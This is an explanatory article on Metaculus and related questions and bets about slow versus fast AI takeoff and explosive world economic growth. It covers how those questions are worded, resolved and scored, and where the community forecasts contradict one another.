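# Metaculus questions on slow AI takeoff and explosive world economic growth

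## The growth thresholds and where they come from

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events and build a record of their accuracy. Since 2018 it has hosted several questions about how fast advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might change the world, with the answers measured in economic growth. One is whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Others are whether, or when, output will grow by 25% or 30% in a year. The four-year test comes from a debate among AI researchers about the speed of an AI "takeoff", and the 30% threshold comes from research on the very long history of economic growth.

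Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and submit a probability, or a probability distribution if the answer is a date or a number. Metaculus combines these into a "community prediction", the median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. If three equally weighted forecasts are 80%, 60% and 20%, the community prediction is 60%, and it stays there if the lowest forecast drops to 1%. The community prediction excludes bots' forecasts by default, and the site hides it for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the method more loosely as a "time-weighted aggregation" of individual forecasts. Metaculus is not a prediction market, because users don't stake money but compete for accuracy scores, rankings and some prizes.

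### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

World output, or gross world product, is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. It equals population times average income, so it can double through growth in either or both. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small effect on the world to having an overwhelming one.

People had argued about the speed of takeoff for years without agreeing on how to measure it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. But the criteria for deciding that a takeoff had happened were generally ambiguous, as AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) points out.

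In the February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that a statistician could in principle carry out. Christiano predicted that output would double over a full four-year period before it ever doubled within one year. The essay also predicted that output will double in eight years before it doubles in two, and so on for other pairs in the same ratio. Takeoff is fast if a one-year doubling arrives without an earlier four-year doubling. The main criterion became a Metaculus question about five weeks later, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018), and the eight-year version followed in *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022).

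"Slow" can mislead here, because a takeoff that passes Christiano's test might take only a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Christiano also thought that a slow takeoff meant AI would have a larger effect earlier, because the economic upheaval begins while the systems are still well short of superintelligent.

The reasoning behind the prediction has two steps, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed in a long written exchange (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, is a prominent defender of the fast view). First, before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. Second, the slightly worse one would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast as its successor could. Christiano gave the example of an AI too weak to produce growth of 100% a year but strong enough for, say, 50%, and thought it would probably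 come years rather than months before the stronger one. In a fast takeoff, growth would jump from 3% a year to 3,000% with no period of 30% growth in between. Christiano was interested in output mainly as an indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

Hardly anyone would deny the first step. The argument depends mostly on the second, which requires that a small shortfall in ability cause only a small shortfall in economic effect. Christiano thought the history of technology mostly supported this, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. Christiano thought the best counterargument was that humans and chimpanzees have fairly similar brains but very different effects on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the kind of usefulness a scientist or an engineer has, whereas AI developers work directly on usefulness, so it should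 increase more steadily in AI.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Growth compounds, so halving the doubling time takes rather more than twice the growth rate. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year,

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 30% this gives 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years |
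| 9.1% | 8 years |
| 18.9% | 4 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 41.4% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to a 2021 summary by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. To double in four years, it would have to grow about six times as fast on average.

Neither the 30% line nor Christiano's criterion implies the other. If output grows by a steady 20% a year, after four years it reaches 1.2⁴ = 2.07 times its starting level, which is a four-year doubling without a single 30% year. If growth instead hits 30% once and then falls back to 3% for three years, output reaches only 1.3 × 1.03³ = 1.42 times its starting level. With two years at 30%, the other two would need growth of nearly 9% each to complete the doubling, while three years at 30% would be enough on their own. A one-year doubling means growth of 100%, so it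 always clears the 30% line, whether or not a four-year doubling came first.

Takeoffs that are slow by Christiano's criterion can still be very abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much (two units become four). Four years before that doubling began, AI produced about an eightieth of what humans did. The total therefore rose from about one unit to two over those four years, and ordinary human growth pushes it past a full doubling, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only half as much as humans. The total has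 then risen by only about 50% over the preceding four years, before counting human growth, so the takeoff counts as fast. In this simple model, the classification depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three a year, though people living through either case would probably find it sudden.

### Where the 30% line comes from

The usual reference for the 30% threshold is Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy, also from 2021, which defined "explosive growth" as growth of world output above 30% a year. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%, which a naive extrapolation puts within a few decades. Davidson's colleague David Roodman had fitted a curve to estimates of output going back to 10,000 BC. The curve reaches infinity by 2047, so it must stop matching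 actual output at some point. But income per person in the richest economies has grown at about 2% a year for the past 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Davidson gave weight to both trends.

The 30% threshold is roughly ten times the normal growth rate, not a natural boundary in economics. Others had used similar thresholds before Davidson named this one and argued about it at length. Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy researcher, had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives growth of world output to roughly 20–30% a year. Matthew Barnett had also used a 30% threshold in the Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, which opened in January 2020, the year before Davidson's report appeared.

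At that pace, by Davidson's comparison, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Davidson put the probability that AI drives such growth this century at 10% or more, based on a probability of somewhat over 30% that human-level AI arrives in time and over a third that explosive growth then follows. In the same summary, Davidson gave a probability of at least 25% to the opposite outcome, a world economy that by 2100 doubles only every 50 years or so. Economists had been far more conservative in a survey that Davidson cites. Every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100, though the survey did not prompt them to think about advanced AI.

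The standard explanation for why AI might cause explosive growth when computers and electricity did not is that AI could replace labour. For most of history, on one prominent theory, new ideas supported more people, who came up with more ideas, and growth sped up. This feedback loop ended around 1880, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. AI that can do nearly all human work would restore it, because an economy can reinvest its output to build more AI but not to make more workers. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three versions of this argument. In the first, growth accelerates if the returns to capital (now including AI workers) and the returns to research add up to more than one. An estimate for the United States puts the returns to research at 0.32, so the returns to capital need only exceed 0.68, where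 a value of one would mean that doubling all the machines doubles output. The second version assumes no technical progress. If an AI equal to one worker costs about $15,000, an economy that saves a fifth of its output can pass 30% growth just by building more of them, though this fails at 2023 hardware prices if the human brain does ten times more computation than assumed. In the third, automating 90% of tasks could produce a one-off hundredfold rise in output, even if the remaining tasks were a fairly serious bottleneck, and growth would be explosive if that rise were spread over a decade.

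Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation of physical work, AI too unreliable to deploy, and customers who want a human being. They rate each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They acknowledge that several unlikely obstacles can still add up, and that the obstacles are probably correlated to some degree. They conclude that, given near-complete automation, explosive growth by the end of the century is about as likely as not. That seems a fair reading of models that nobody has been able to test anywhere near these growth rates. Their definition requires output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound after a catastrophe would not count, as it could under a plain 30% growth threshold.

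### Has anything like a fast takeoff happened before?

Christiano's criterion is a ratio, so it can be checked against slower periods of history. The research group AI Impacts did this in 2020, using estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of which come from a series that the economist J. Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998. For each date, the researchers calculated how long output had taken to double (*n* years), then looked for an earlier doubling that took 4*n* years or less and ended before the *n*-year doubling began.

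They found two apparent cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, it doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. This second case overlaps with the beginning of agriculture. Output also doubled in the three centuries after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, but this case does not qualify because output had doubled within the 1,200 years up to AD 1200. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list because it was a slow takeoff by Christiano's ratio.

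The evidence is thin. Figures for early output rest largely on guesses about population and an assumption that income per head hardly changed. For the older case, AI Impacts had no observed doubling to compare with, so it extrapolated. Output had taken about 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and at that pace the $1.8 billion needed to double it would take 45,000 years. A note from May 2020 also marks the study's spreadsheet as temporarily wrong. Open Philanthropy gives a doubling time of about 3,000 years for the world economy 10,000 years ago. If that is right, a doubling in under 4,000 years had probably already happened before 4000 BC, and the later of the two precedents would no longer count as one. History would still contain a sharp break, but earlier, near the start of farming.

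Christiano had believed something similar. In a later online discussion, Christiano said the threshold was set to break any plausible historical precedent, and another participant brought up the AI Impacts result. Christiano conceded the mistake and reworded the claim to say that a fast takeoff would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. Christiano still had some doubts about the ancient numbers and expected later revisions to soften the jumps, but granted that even then a factor of four would not look so extreme. Christiano could not remember exactly why the factor was four, but guessed that the choice had involved looking at the same data.

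## How the questions are worded and settled

Every Metaculus question has a title, resolution criteria that decide how it ends, and often fine print for odd cases. Metaculus' *FAQ* compares the criteria to a legal contract. Only the site's administrators can settle, or "resolve", a question, and they follow the written text wherever they can. A yes-or-no question can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled, and nobody gets a score for the last two. Administrators choose Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question turned out to be false.

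Two of the growth questions are about the order of events. Number 736 repeats Christiano's criterion almost word for word, and number 10574 is the eight-year version. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely 2020, number 5406) drops the comparison and requires only a four-year doubling before 2050. A fast takeoff would also produce a Yes, because if output doubles in one year, it at least doubles over any four years that include that year, unless it falls in the other three.

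Other questions start from the arrival of AI that can do roughly what people can. Barnett's question 3477 is whether world GDP will grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after the development of human-level AI. In question 7018, Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), forecasters estimate the gap between AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term for much the same thing) and the first year in which output is 25% above every earlier year. Question 26249, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth* (2024), opened alongside two questions about income. One of them, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be world GDP per capita* (2024), counts only biological humans, while the other also counts digital ones. If people made billions of copies of digital minds, output per head could fall when digital people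 are counted, even if every biological human grew richer.

The remaining questions are about growth from any cause. Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* (2020), number 4050, is about the highest growth in any single year of the 21st century. In another Metaculus question, forecasters predict the year in which real world GDP will first exceed 130% of its previous peak. Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), number 21914, uses the same 130% threshold but has a deadline of 1 January 2043.

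In the table, the closing date is the last day on which anyone can change a forecast.

| Question | Subject | Opened | Closes | Scheduled resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 736 | Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | 29 March 2018 | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2050 |
| 10574 | Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | 7 April 2022 | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2049 |
| 5406 | Any four-year doubling before 2050 | 14 October 2020 | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2050 |
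| 3477 | A 30% year within 15 years of human-level AI | 14 January 2020 | 11 April 2061 | 1 January 2100 |
| 7018 | Gap between AGI and the first 25% year | 4 May 2021 | 1 January 2050 | 1 January 2200 |
| 26249 | Growth five years after AGI | 22 July 2024 | 1 January 2036 | 1 January 2036 |
| 4050 | Highest growth in any year this century | 5 June 2020 | 30 December 2100 | 1 January 2101 |
| 21914 | Caplan's bet against a 30% year | 21 March 2024 | 31 December 2042 | 1 January 2043 |

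Similar titles can set different criteria. The titles of 7018, 21914 and the 130% date question all include a previous-peak rule, so a recovery from a slump is not enough. The title of 3477 has no such rule and omits the word "real", so on the title alone a burst of inflation could push GDP past the threshold. The AI conditions can also conflict with the scheduled resolution dates. Human-level AI that arrived in 2090 would leave only ten of question 3477's 15 years before its scheduled resolution, and question 26249 could resolve on time only if AGI arrived by the start of 2031. It is also unclear whether "average annual" growth in 26249 means the average over the question's five-year period or the rate at the end of it.

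The title of Question 7018 does not settle whether a positive answer puts a year of 25% growth before AGI or after it. Answers run from −50 to 50 years. Grammatically, "how many years before (or after)" suggests that positive means before. But the usual theory is that AGI causes the growth, so many forecasters probably take positive to mean after. The median forecast is positive. If positive means before, forecasters expect 25% growth before AGI exists, which would be surprising. They more likely meant after AGI.

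### Question 736 in four possible futures

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a "Clairvoyance Test" from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question writer imagines giving the question to someone who can see the future, and checks whether that person could say definitively how it resolves. The title of question 736 does well on this test in some futures but not in others. The readings below are based only on the title, and the question's fine print could override any of them.

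In a slow takeoff, if output doubles between 2031 and 2035 and then doubles again during 2037, the answer is clearly Yes. If growth instead slows after 2035 and output never doubles in a single year, Yes still seems the sensible answer, even though there is no one-year doubling for the four-year doubling to precede. Administrators could resolve the question as soon as the four-year doubling was complete, since any later one-year doubling would come after it. A stricter reader might say that both doublings have to happen, in which case the question would stay open.

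The title would also allow a Yes that has nothing to do with AI. If a war or a pandemic halved world output, a full recovery within four years would count as a doubling. A rule that compared output with its previous peak would exclude this case.

In a fast takeoff the answer should be No, but only if the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Suppose output grows by 3% a year and then doubles smoothly over the next 12 months. A little over ten months into that doubling, output is already twice its level four years earlier. A four-year doubling therefore finishes about a month and a half before the one-year doubling, even though almost all of the growth came in those ten months. If overlapping intervals counted, nearly every fast takeoff would be classified as slow.

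Question 10574 is worse in this respect. Read literally, its title requires the eight-year doubling to "complete" before a two-year doubling does, which would happen in almost any takeoff that didn't follow a recent slump.

In annual statistics, both doublings would first appear in the same year's figure, so neither would come "before" the other. Quarterly figures could separate them. World output might also be measured at market exchange rates or adjusted for price differences between countries. The two measures give different weights to fast-growing economies, so one could double in four years while the other fell slightly short. These choices of data could decide a close case, but they wouldn't matter if growth went from 3% to 3,000%.

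The third possibility is that output has not doubled within any four-year or one-year period by 2050. Kiely's question would then resolve as No, because its title includes the 2050 date. The title of 736 does not, and a scheduled resolution date on Metaculus is "often just a guess" and is not binding. Under the guidelines, question writers should state the relevant period in the text for this reason. Question 736 could therefore resolve as No, be annulled, or remain unresolved. Ambiguous would be a poor fit, because everyone would know that neither doubling had happened.

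The choice greatly affects what a forecast means. Someone who gives a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by 2050, 10% to a fast one and 50% to neither should forecast 40% if "neither" counts as No. If "neither" voids the question, only the first two outcomes matter and the forecast should be 40/50, or 80%. If the question stays open, the forecast should be between 40% and 90%, depending on what the person expects after 2050. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore differ by 40 points because they read the title differently.

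Human extinction is the hardest case to settle. In the 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth of about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", with no period of measured explosive growth. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI's transformation of the solar system over a few days could count as the one-year doubling. Otherwise, a future that most people would call the fastest possible takeoff would contain no one-year doubling of output. In either case, nobody would be alive to resolve the question. If people survived but their statistical agencies did not, administrators would probably have to choose Ambiguous, which Metaculus uses when the available material does not contain the answer.

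### Waiting until 2050 for a score

Metaculus scores forecasters when a question resolves. Someone who forecast on question 736 in its first week may wait almost 32 years for a result, though a four-year doubling that finished in 2035 would presumably settle the question then. Those who expect nothing unusual wait the longest. The scheduled date for question 7018 is in 2200, so anyone who forecasts that AGI or the growth will never come has no realistic prospect of a score.

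The usual reason to take Metaculus forecasts seriously, that forecasters get feedback and improve, is weaker for questions like 736 because none of them has resolved. Forecasters can build good records on elections or unemployment figures, but not yet on these questions. They also have little reason to update their forecasts often when the next reward is decades away.

Question 736 closes to forecasts on 1 January 2030, about 37% of the way to its resolution. This is earlier than Metaculus used to recommend. Because of how scoring then worked, it advised authors to close a question between half and two-thirds of the way through. For an event that may or may not happen, it now advises keeping forecasting open until shortly before resolution. If a takeoff began in 2031, the last forecast on question 736 would be at least a year old and could not take into account any evidence from the takeoff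 itself.

The possibility of extinction creates a different problem, which a shorter deadline would reduce but not remove. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to a slow takeoff, 20% to a fast takeoff that people survive, and 50% to a fast takeoff that kills everyone. Their honest probability of a Yes is 30%. But forecasters are scored only if people survive, and in those cases the chance of a Yes is 30/50, or 60%. A forecaster who cared only about points would therefore enter 60%, as though extinction were impossible. It is hard to know how many people on Metaculus do this. Many probably report what they believe, but for reasons other than the scoring system.

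*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes one proposed remedy, "reciprocal scoring", in which skilled forecasters try to predict each other's judgments on topics that are hard to score objectively, such as long-range scenarios. This can produce a score next month instead of in 2050. But the method works only as well as the group's judgment, because if everyone in the group shares a mistake about takeoff, forecasters earn points for predicting that mistake.

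### Bets with clearer terms

Even when people bet money on a forecast and write down the terms, the wording can be unclear. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a 2016 bet on whether some restaurant would regularly sell a cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, nobody was sure what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant, and the two sides needed an arbiter.

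Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* sets out two bets on explosive growth that Barnett made in 2023. Barnett wins the first, against Ted Sanders, if by 1 January 2043 either real gross world product or world energy consumption in any year exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. Sanders would then pay Barnett the current value of $4,000 invested in an S&P 500 index fund in July 2023. If neither happens, Barnett pays Sanders the value of $1,000 invested the same way. The energy condition gives Barnett a second way to win in case AI transforms physical production in a way that GDP doesn't capture.

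The bet with Caplan, an economist, is on output alone. Barnett will either receive the value of $2,000 of S&P 500 shares bought in July 2023 or pay the value of $500 worth. Caplan tied the stakes to the stock market because, if Barnett is right about growth, a fixed $2,000 would be a trivial sum by 2043. The bet is off if either of them dies before it is settled. Caplan argues that planning rules, shortages and politics will slow AI down. He asked how output could "more than double in a year" when building permits take a decade, though the bet requires growth of only just over 30%.

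These terms are clearer than the title of 736 because they set a deadline and exclude rebounds from a slump. If the required growth hasn't happened by the deadline, Caplan wins. But Caplan and Barnett named no data series in their published terms, and nobody will have an output figure for 2042 on 1 January 2043, so there could be a dispute about that last year. The title of the Metaculus question on the bet asks whether Caplan will "win", but neither he nor Barnett wins if either of them dies before 2043.

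Barnett's market on the prediction site Manifold, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year*, is closer to fully specified. It can resolve Yes based on a figure from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or another highly credible institution, and otherwise resolves No. Because one institution's figure is enough, disagreement between institutions would favour Yes.

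*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has the most carefully drafted terms. The economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed on them with three other people in August 2026. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side with $25,000 each, against $200,000 from Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per head in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarterly figure up to one year earlier. A 15% rise after a 10% fall would not count, because it would leave output per head only 3.5% above the old peak.

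The parties named a series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), along with its method of adjusting for inflation. They will count only human beings in the population, even if official statisticians start to include AI systems. MacAskill's side wins as soon as a BEA release shows a qualifying quarter. If none has appeared by the time the BEA first publishes a figure for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034, Moll's side wins. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the BEA's third estimate of that quarter. Later revisions do not change the result of a settled bet. If the BEA abandoned the series, an arbiter would decide the bet.

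The bet's terms address most of the gaps in the title of question 736: the data source, a rebound, the possibility that nothing happens, and the loss of official figures. They don't cover extinction, and no bet could. The bettors are trusted to pay, with no money held in advance, and the amounts rise with consumer prices.

The bet's terms are precise, but they cover only the United States. If the United States produced a quarter of world output and grew by 15% while everyone else grew by 3%, world output would rise by only 6%. MacAskill's side could therefore win in a year when world growth was well short of explosive. It could also lose while AI transformed production elsewhere. The bet also cannot distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one, because a single year of 15% growth is enough to win it, and that year might come early in a gradual acceleration or just before a jump.

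## What forecasters have predicted and whether the answers agree

In October 2025 the community prediction on question 736 was 57%, from 222 forecasters, so they leaned slightly towards a slow takeoff. Most of the other growth questions had far fewer forecasters, and several of the forecasts contradict each other. In the table, forecasts of a number or a date are medians, and the last column shows the number of forecasters at the later date.

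| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 736: four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | 57% (December 2024) | 57% (October 2025) | 222 |
| 10574: eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | 61% (September 2025) | 61% (October 2025) | 45 |
| 5406: any four-year doubling before 2050 | 34% (December 2024) | 43% (October 2025) | 92 |
| 3477: a 30% year within 15 years of human-level AI | 57% (autumn 2024) | 58% (October 2025) | 174 |
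| First year above 130% of the previous peak | March 2051 (autumn 2024) | January 2055 (October 2025) | 114 |
| 21914: Caplan wins his bet | – | 85% (November 2025) | 43 |
| 4050: highest growth in any year this century | 11.5% (February 2025) | 11.3% (August 2026) | 52 |
| 7018: gap between AGI and the first 25% year | 3.96 years (January 2025) | 3.35 years (July 2026) | 69 |
| 26249: growth five years after AGI | 10.5% (autumn 2024) | 6.0% (June 2026) | 35 |
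| World growth in 2030 | 3.8% (November 2025) | 4.4% (June 2026) | 36 |

The medians hide a lot of disagreement. In December 2024, the middle half of the forecasts on question 736 ran from 43% to 67%, according to Metaculus. On Kiely's question, number 5406, it ran from 5% to 50%, so about a quarter of forecasters thought a four-year doubling before 2050 very unlikely, and another quarter thought it at least as likely as not. The median was 34%, but possibly few forecasters gave an estimate close to it.

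### Small crowds that rarely change

The community prediction on Question 736 was 57% in December 2024, April 2025 and October 2025, and the question gained one forecaster over those ten months. In April, Metaculus listed the middle half of forecasts as 40% to 65%, so a few people had presumably revised their answers. Kiely's question also gained one forecaster over the ten months, but its forecast rose by nine points.

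A single new forecaster can cause such a rise when forecasts are divided. Suppose five people forecast 5%, one forecasts 34% and five forecast 50%. The median is 34%. If a twelfth person forecasts 60%, the median rises to 42%, halfway between 34% and 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. Existing forecasters may also have revised their answers on Kiely's question, but the rise is weak evidence that opinion in general had shifted.

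The upper end of the forecast for question 4050 moved even more. In February 2025, the Metaculus median for the century's highest annual growth was 11.5%, with a quarter of the probability above 76%. By November, five more people had forecast and the upper quartile had dropped to 30%. The probability of extreme growth had fallen a lot, although the median barely changed.

The forecasts for questions 736, 5406, 10574 and 3477 in the table date from October 2025 or earlier, so they don't reflect AI developments in 2026. More recent forecasts on two other questions moved in opposite directions. The median for Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?*, which Matthew Barnett wrote in 2020, rose from 3.8% to 4.4% between November 2025 and June 2026. The forecast for growth five years after AGI fell from 10.5% in autumn 2024 to 7.6% on Metaculus in July 2025 and 6.0% in June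 2026. Forecasters may have come to expect AGI sooner, with less time for factories and power plants to catch up, or they may have begun to count less capable systems as AGI. With about 35 people on each question, a few new opinions could also explain both changes.

### Can a slow takeoff be likelier than a four-year doubling?

A slow takeoff before 2050 requires a four-year doubling before 2050, so it can't be the more likely of the two. If a future with neither doubling counts as No on question 736, the forecast there should therefore be no higher than the 43% on Kiely's question, but it is 57%. The gap was wider in December 2024, at 57% against 34%.

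The two forecasts do fit together if question 736 is void when neither doubling happens. In that case 57% is the probability that a takeoff is slow, given that one happens by 2050. Suppose also that any one-year doubling makes Kiely's question resolve Yes. Then 43% is the probability of a takeoff of either kind, and the two forecasts together imply the following. (It is a coincidence that the figures 57% and 43% both appear twice.)

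| Outcome by 2050 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 0.57 × 0.43 | 25% |
| Fast takeoff | 0.43 × 0.43 | 18% |
| Neither | 1 − 0.43 | 57% |

On this reading, the most likely outcome by 2050 is no takeoff, which the forecast on question 736 alone does not show. The December 2024 figures give about 20% for a slow takeoff, 15% for a fast one and 66% for neither. The implied probability of a fast takeoff therefore rose by about three points while the forecast on question 736 stayed at 57%.

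The 18% probably leaves out some fast takeoffs, because forecasters who expect AI to kill everyone before anyone could record a doubling have a reason to give a low probability on Kiely's question.

The numbers can also be consistent if question 736 stays open after 2050. Forecasters might give 25% to a slow takeoff before 2050 and another 32% to one afterwards. They would then have to think that, if nothing has happened by 2050, a slow takeoff still has about a 56% chance of happening eventually. Some people may believe that, but it is impossible to tell from the title alone how many were thinking about the second half of the century.

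The 61% on question 10574 doesn't help to choose between these readings. Taken literally, the question's title gives a Yes in almost any takeoff, so if "neither" voided the question, the forecast should be close to 100%. If "neither" counts as No, 61% could be the probability of an eight-year doubling before 2050. That would be compatible with Kiely's 43%, because an eight-year doubling needs much slower growth. But 61% is also close to the 57% on question 736, so many forecasters probably treated 10574 as the same question about the shape of the takeoff and did not think much about overlapping intervals.

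### How likely is a year of 30% growth?

The forecasts for a year of 30% growth are harder to reconcile. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the first year in which output exceeds 130% of its previous peak was January 2055. The middle half of the distribution ran from December 2035 to 2123, which implies a chance of between 50% and 75% that such a year will come by the end of the century.

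In August 2026, the median forecast on question 4050, which asks for the highest growth in any year this century, was 11.3%, and the upper quartile was 28.9%. This implies a probability of just under 25% that a 30% year will occur before 2101, less than half the probability implied by the date question. The forecasts on the two questions were closer in February 2025, when question 4050's upper quartile was 76%, implying a probability between 25% and 50%.

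The forecasts on Kiely's question are also hard to reconcile with those on question 4050. Kiely's forecasters gave a 43% chance that output would double within four years before 2050. Such a doubling requires growth of at least 18.9% in one of the four years, but a smooth curve through question 4050's median and upper quartile implies only about a 36% chance of such a year in the whole century. A curve with a different shape could close this gap, so the forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other.

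Question 3477 makes the forecasts harder to reconcile. If there is a 58% chance that human-level AI leads to a year of 30% growth within 15 years, the overall probability of such a year can stay below 25% only if human-level AI has less than a 43% chance of arriving in time. Yet in October 2025 Metaculus users gave a 75% chance that "transformative AI" would exist by January 2069, with a median of May 2042. If "transformative AI" meant human-level AI, the probability of a year of 30% growth would be at least 0.75 × 0.58, or about 44%. The two terms can differ, but they would have to differ a lot to remove the conflict.

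The date question and the Caplan question also contradict each other over the next two decades. The date question's lower quartile implies a 25% chance of a year of 30% growth by the end of 2035. But in November 2025 Metaculus users gave Caplan an 85% chance of winning his bet, which leaves at most a 15% chance of such a year before 2043, even though that period is seven years longer. Linear interpolation between the date question's lower quartile and its median gives about 34% by 2043, more than twice the probability on the Caplan question.

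### Growth after AGI

In July 2026, Metaculus users expected the first year of 25% growth to come 3.35 years after AGI, assuming that positive answers mean "after". In June, users expected growth of only 6.0% five years after AGI. Both forecasts could be right if growth surged and then collapsed, but it would be strange for most forecasters to expect that. Reading the 6.0% as an average over the five years doesn't reconcile them either, because growth of 25% in one year and 3% in the other four would still average 7.1%.

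The spread of answers on question 7018 may explain part of the mismatch. In January 2025 the middle half of the distribution ran from −1.9 to 14.8 years, according to Metaculus, and about a tenth of the probability lay outside the permitted range of −50 to 50. Forecasters therefore put a quarter of the probability on explosive growth starting at least 1.9 years before AGI. Some may expect narrower AI systems to cause this growth, while others may have entered the wrong sign. Question 26249 can resolve on schedule only if AGI arrives early. Someone who expects an early AGI to spread slowly through the economy could also reasonably give a low number there and still expect rapid growth if AGI arrives later.

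Another pair of forecasts implies that growth would accelerate very abruptly. In June 2026, the median date for the first year of growth above 6% was January 2053. That is only two years before the median date for the first year above 30%, as forecast in October 2025. If growth rose from 6% to 30% in two years, there would probably not be time for a four-year doubling before the first 30% year. However, the two medians come from different groups of forecasters and may not describe the same scenario.

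### Why the answers conflict

Median forecasts can look inconsistent even when each forecaster's own answers are consistent. If each forecaster multiplies two probabilities, the median of their results need not equal the product of the two medians. So the 25%, 18% and 57% above are only a rough guide to what forecasters believe about slow and fast takeoffs. This doesn't explain the larger conflicts, because if the same people answered both questions and each gave the rarer event the lower probability, its median would also be lower.

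A more likely explanation is that different people answered the two questions. Only 43 forecasters answered the question about Caplan's bet, compared with 114 for the date question. Each forecaster could be consistent even if the two groups disagreed about growth. The question about the bet may have attracted people who follow economists, and the date question people who follow AI, though the totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

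Some forecasts may also be out of date. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, but on a question with little activity, even the most recent ones may be old. Someone who answered question 4050 in 2020 and never updated their forecast may hold quite different views by now.

The way people enter forecasts could also distort the results. On questions about a number or a date, forecasters draw a probability curve. Someone who expects either ordinary or explosive growth should draw two humps, one around 5% and another far above 30%. A single broad hump is quicker to draw, but it puts much of the probability on growth of 10% or 15%, which the forecaster may consider less likely than either extreme. The limits of the range matter less on question 4050, because its scale runs to 10,000% and forecasters put only 5.8% of the probability beyond that in February 2025.

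Differences in wording explain less than they might seem to. The date question has a previous-peak rule that the title of question 4050 lacks, but this rule makes a year of 30% growth harder to achieve, so it should lower the probability on the date question. The date question and the question about the bet use the same threshold and the same rule. Hidden fine print might still matter, but only if it excluded a great many possible futures from one question and not the other.

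Metaculus forecasters cannot profit directly from these contradictions. In a market, a trader who saw the same event priced at 15% and 34% could buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one until the prices converged. A Metaculus forecaster can only submit a better forecast on each question and wait for a score.

### Markets and bets on the same event

Barnett's markets on Manifold, where people trade with play money, use the 30% threshold with various deadlines. In July 2025, Yes on the market with a 2043 deadline traded at 45%. That market has the same rule as Caplan's bet, so Manifold traders thought the event about three times as likely as Metaculus forecasters did four months later. The 2035 version was at 25% in May 2025, and the 2027 version was at 3% in July. According to a comment on the 2043 market, a 2040 version was at 36%.

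These prices rise with the deadline, as they should, and the 25% for 2035 is close to the forecast from the Metaculus date question. This agreement is only limited support for the date question over the question about Caplan's bet, because the Manifold markets are small too, and traders have little reason to lock up play money until 2043 to correct a price.

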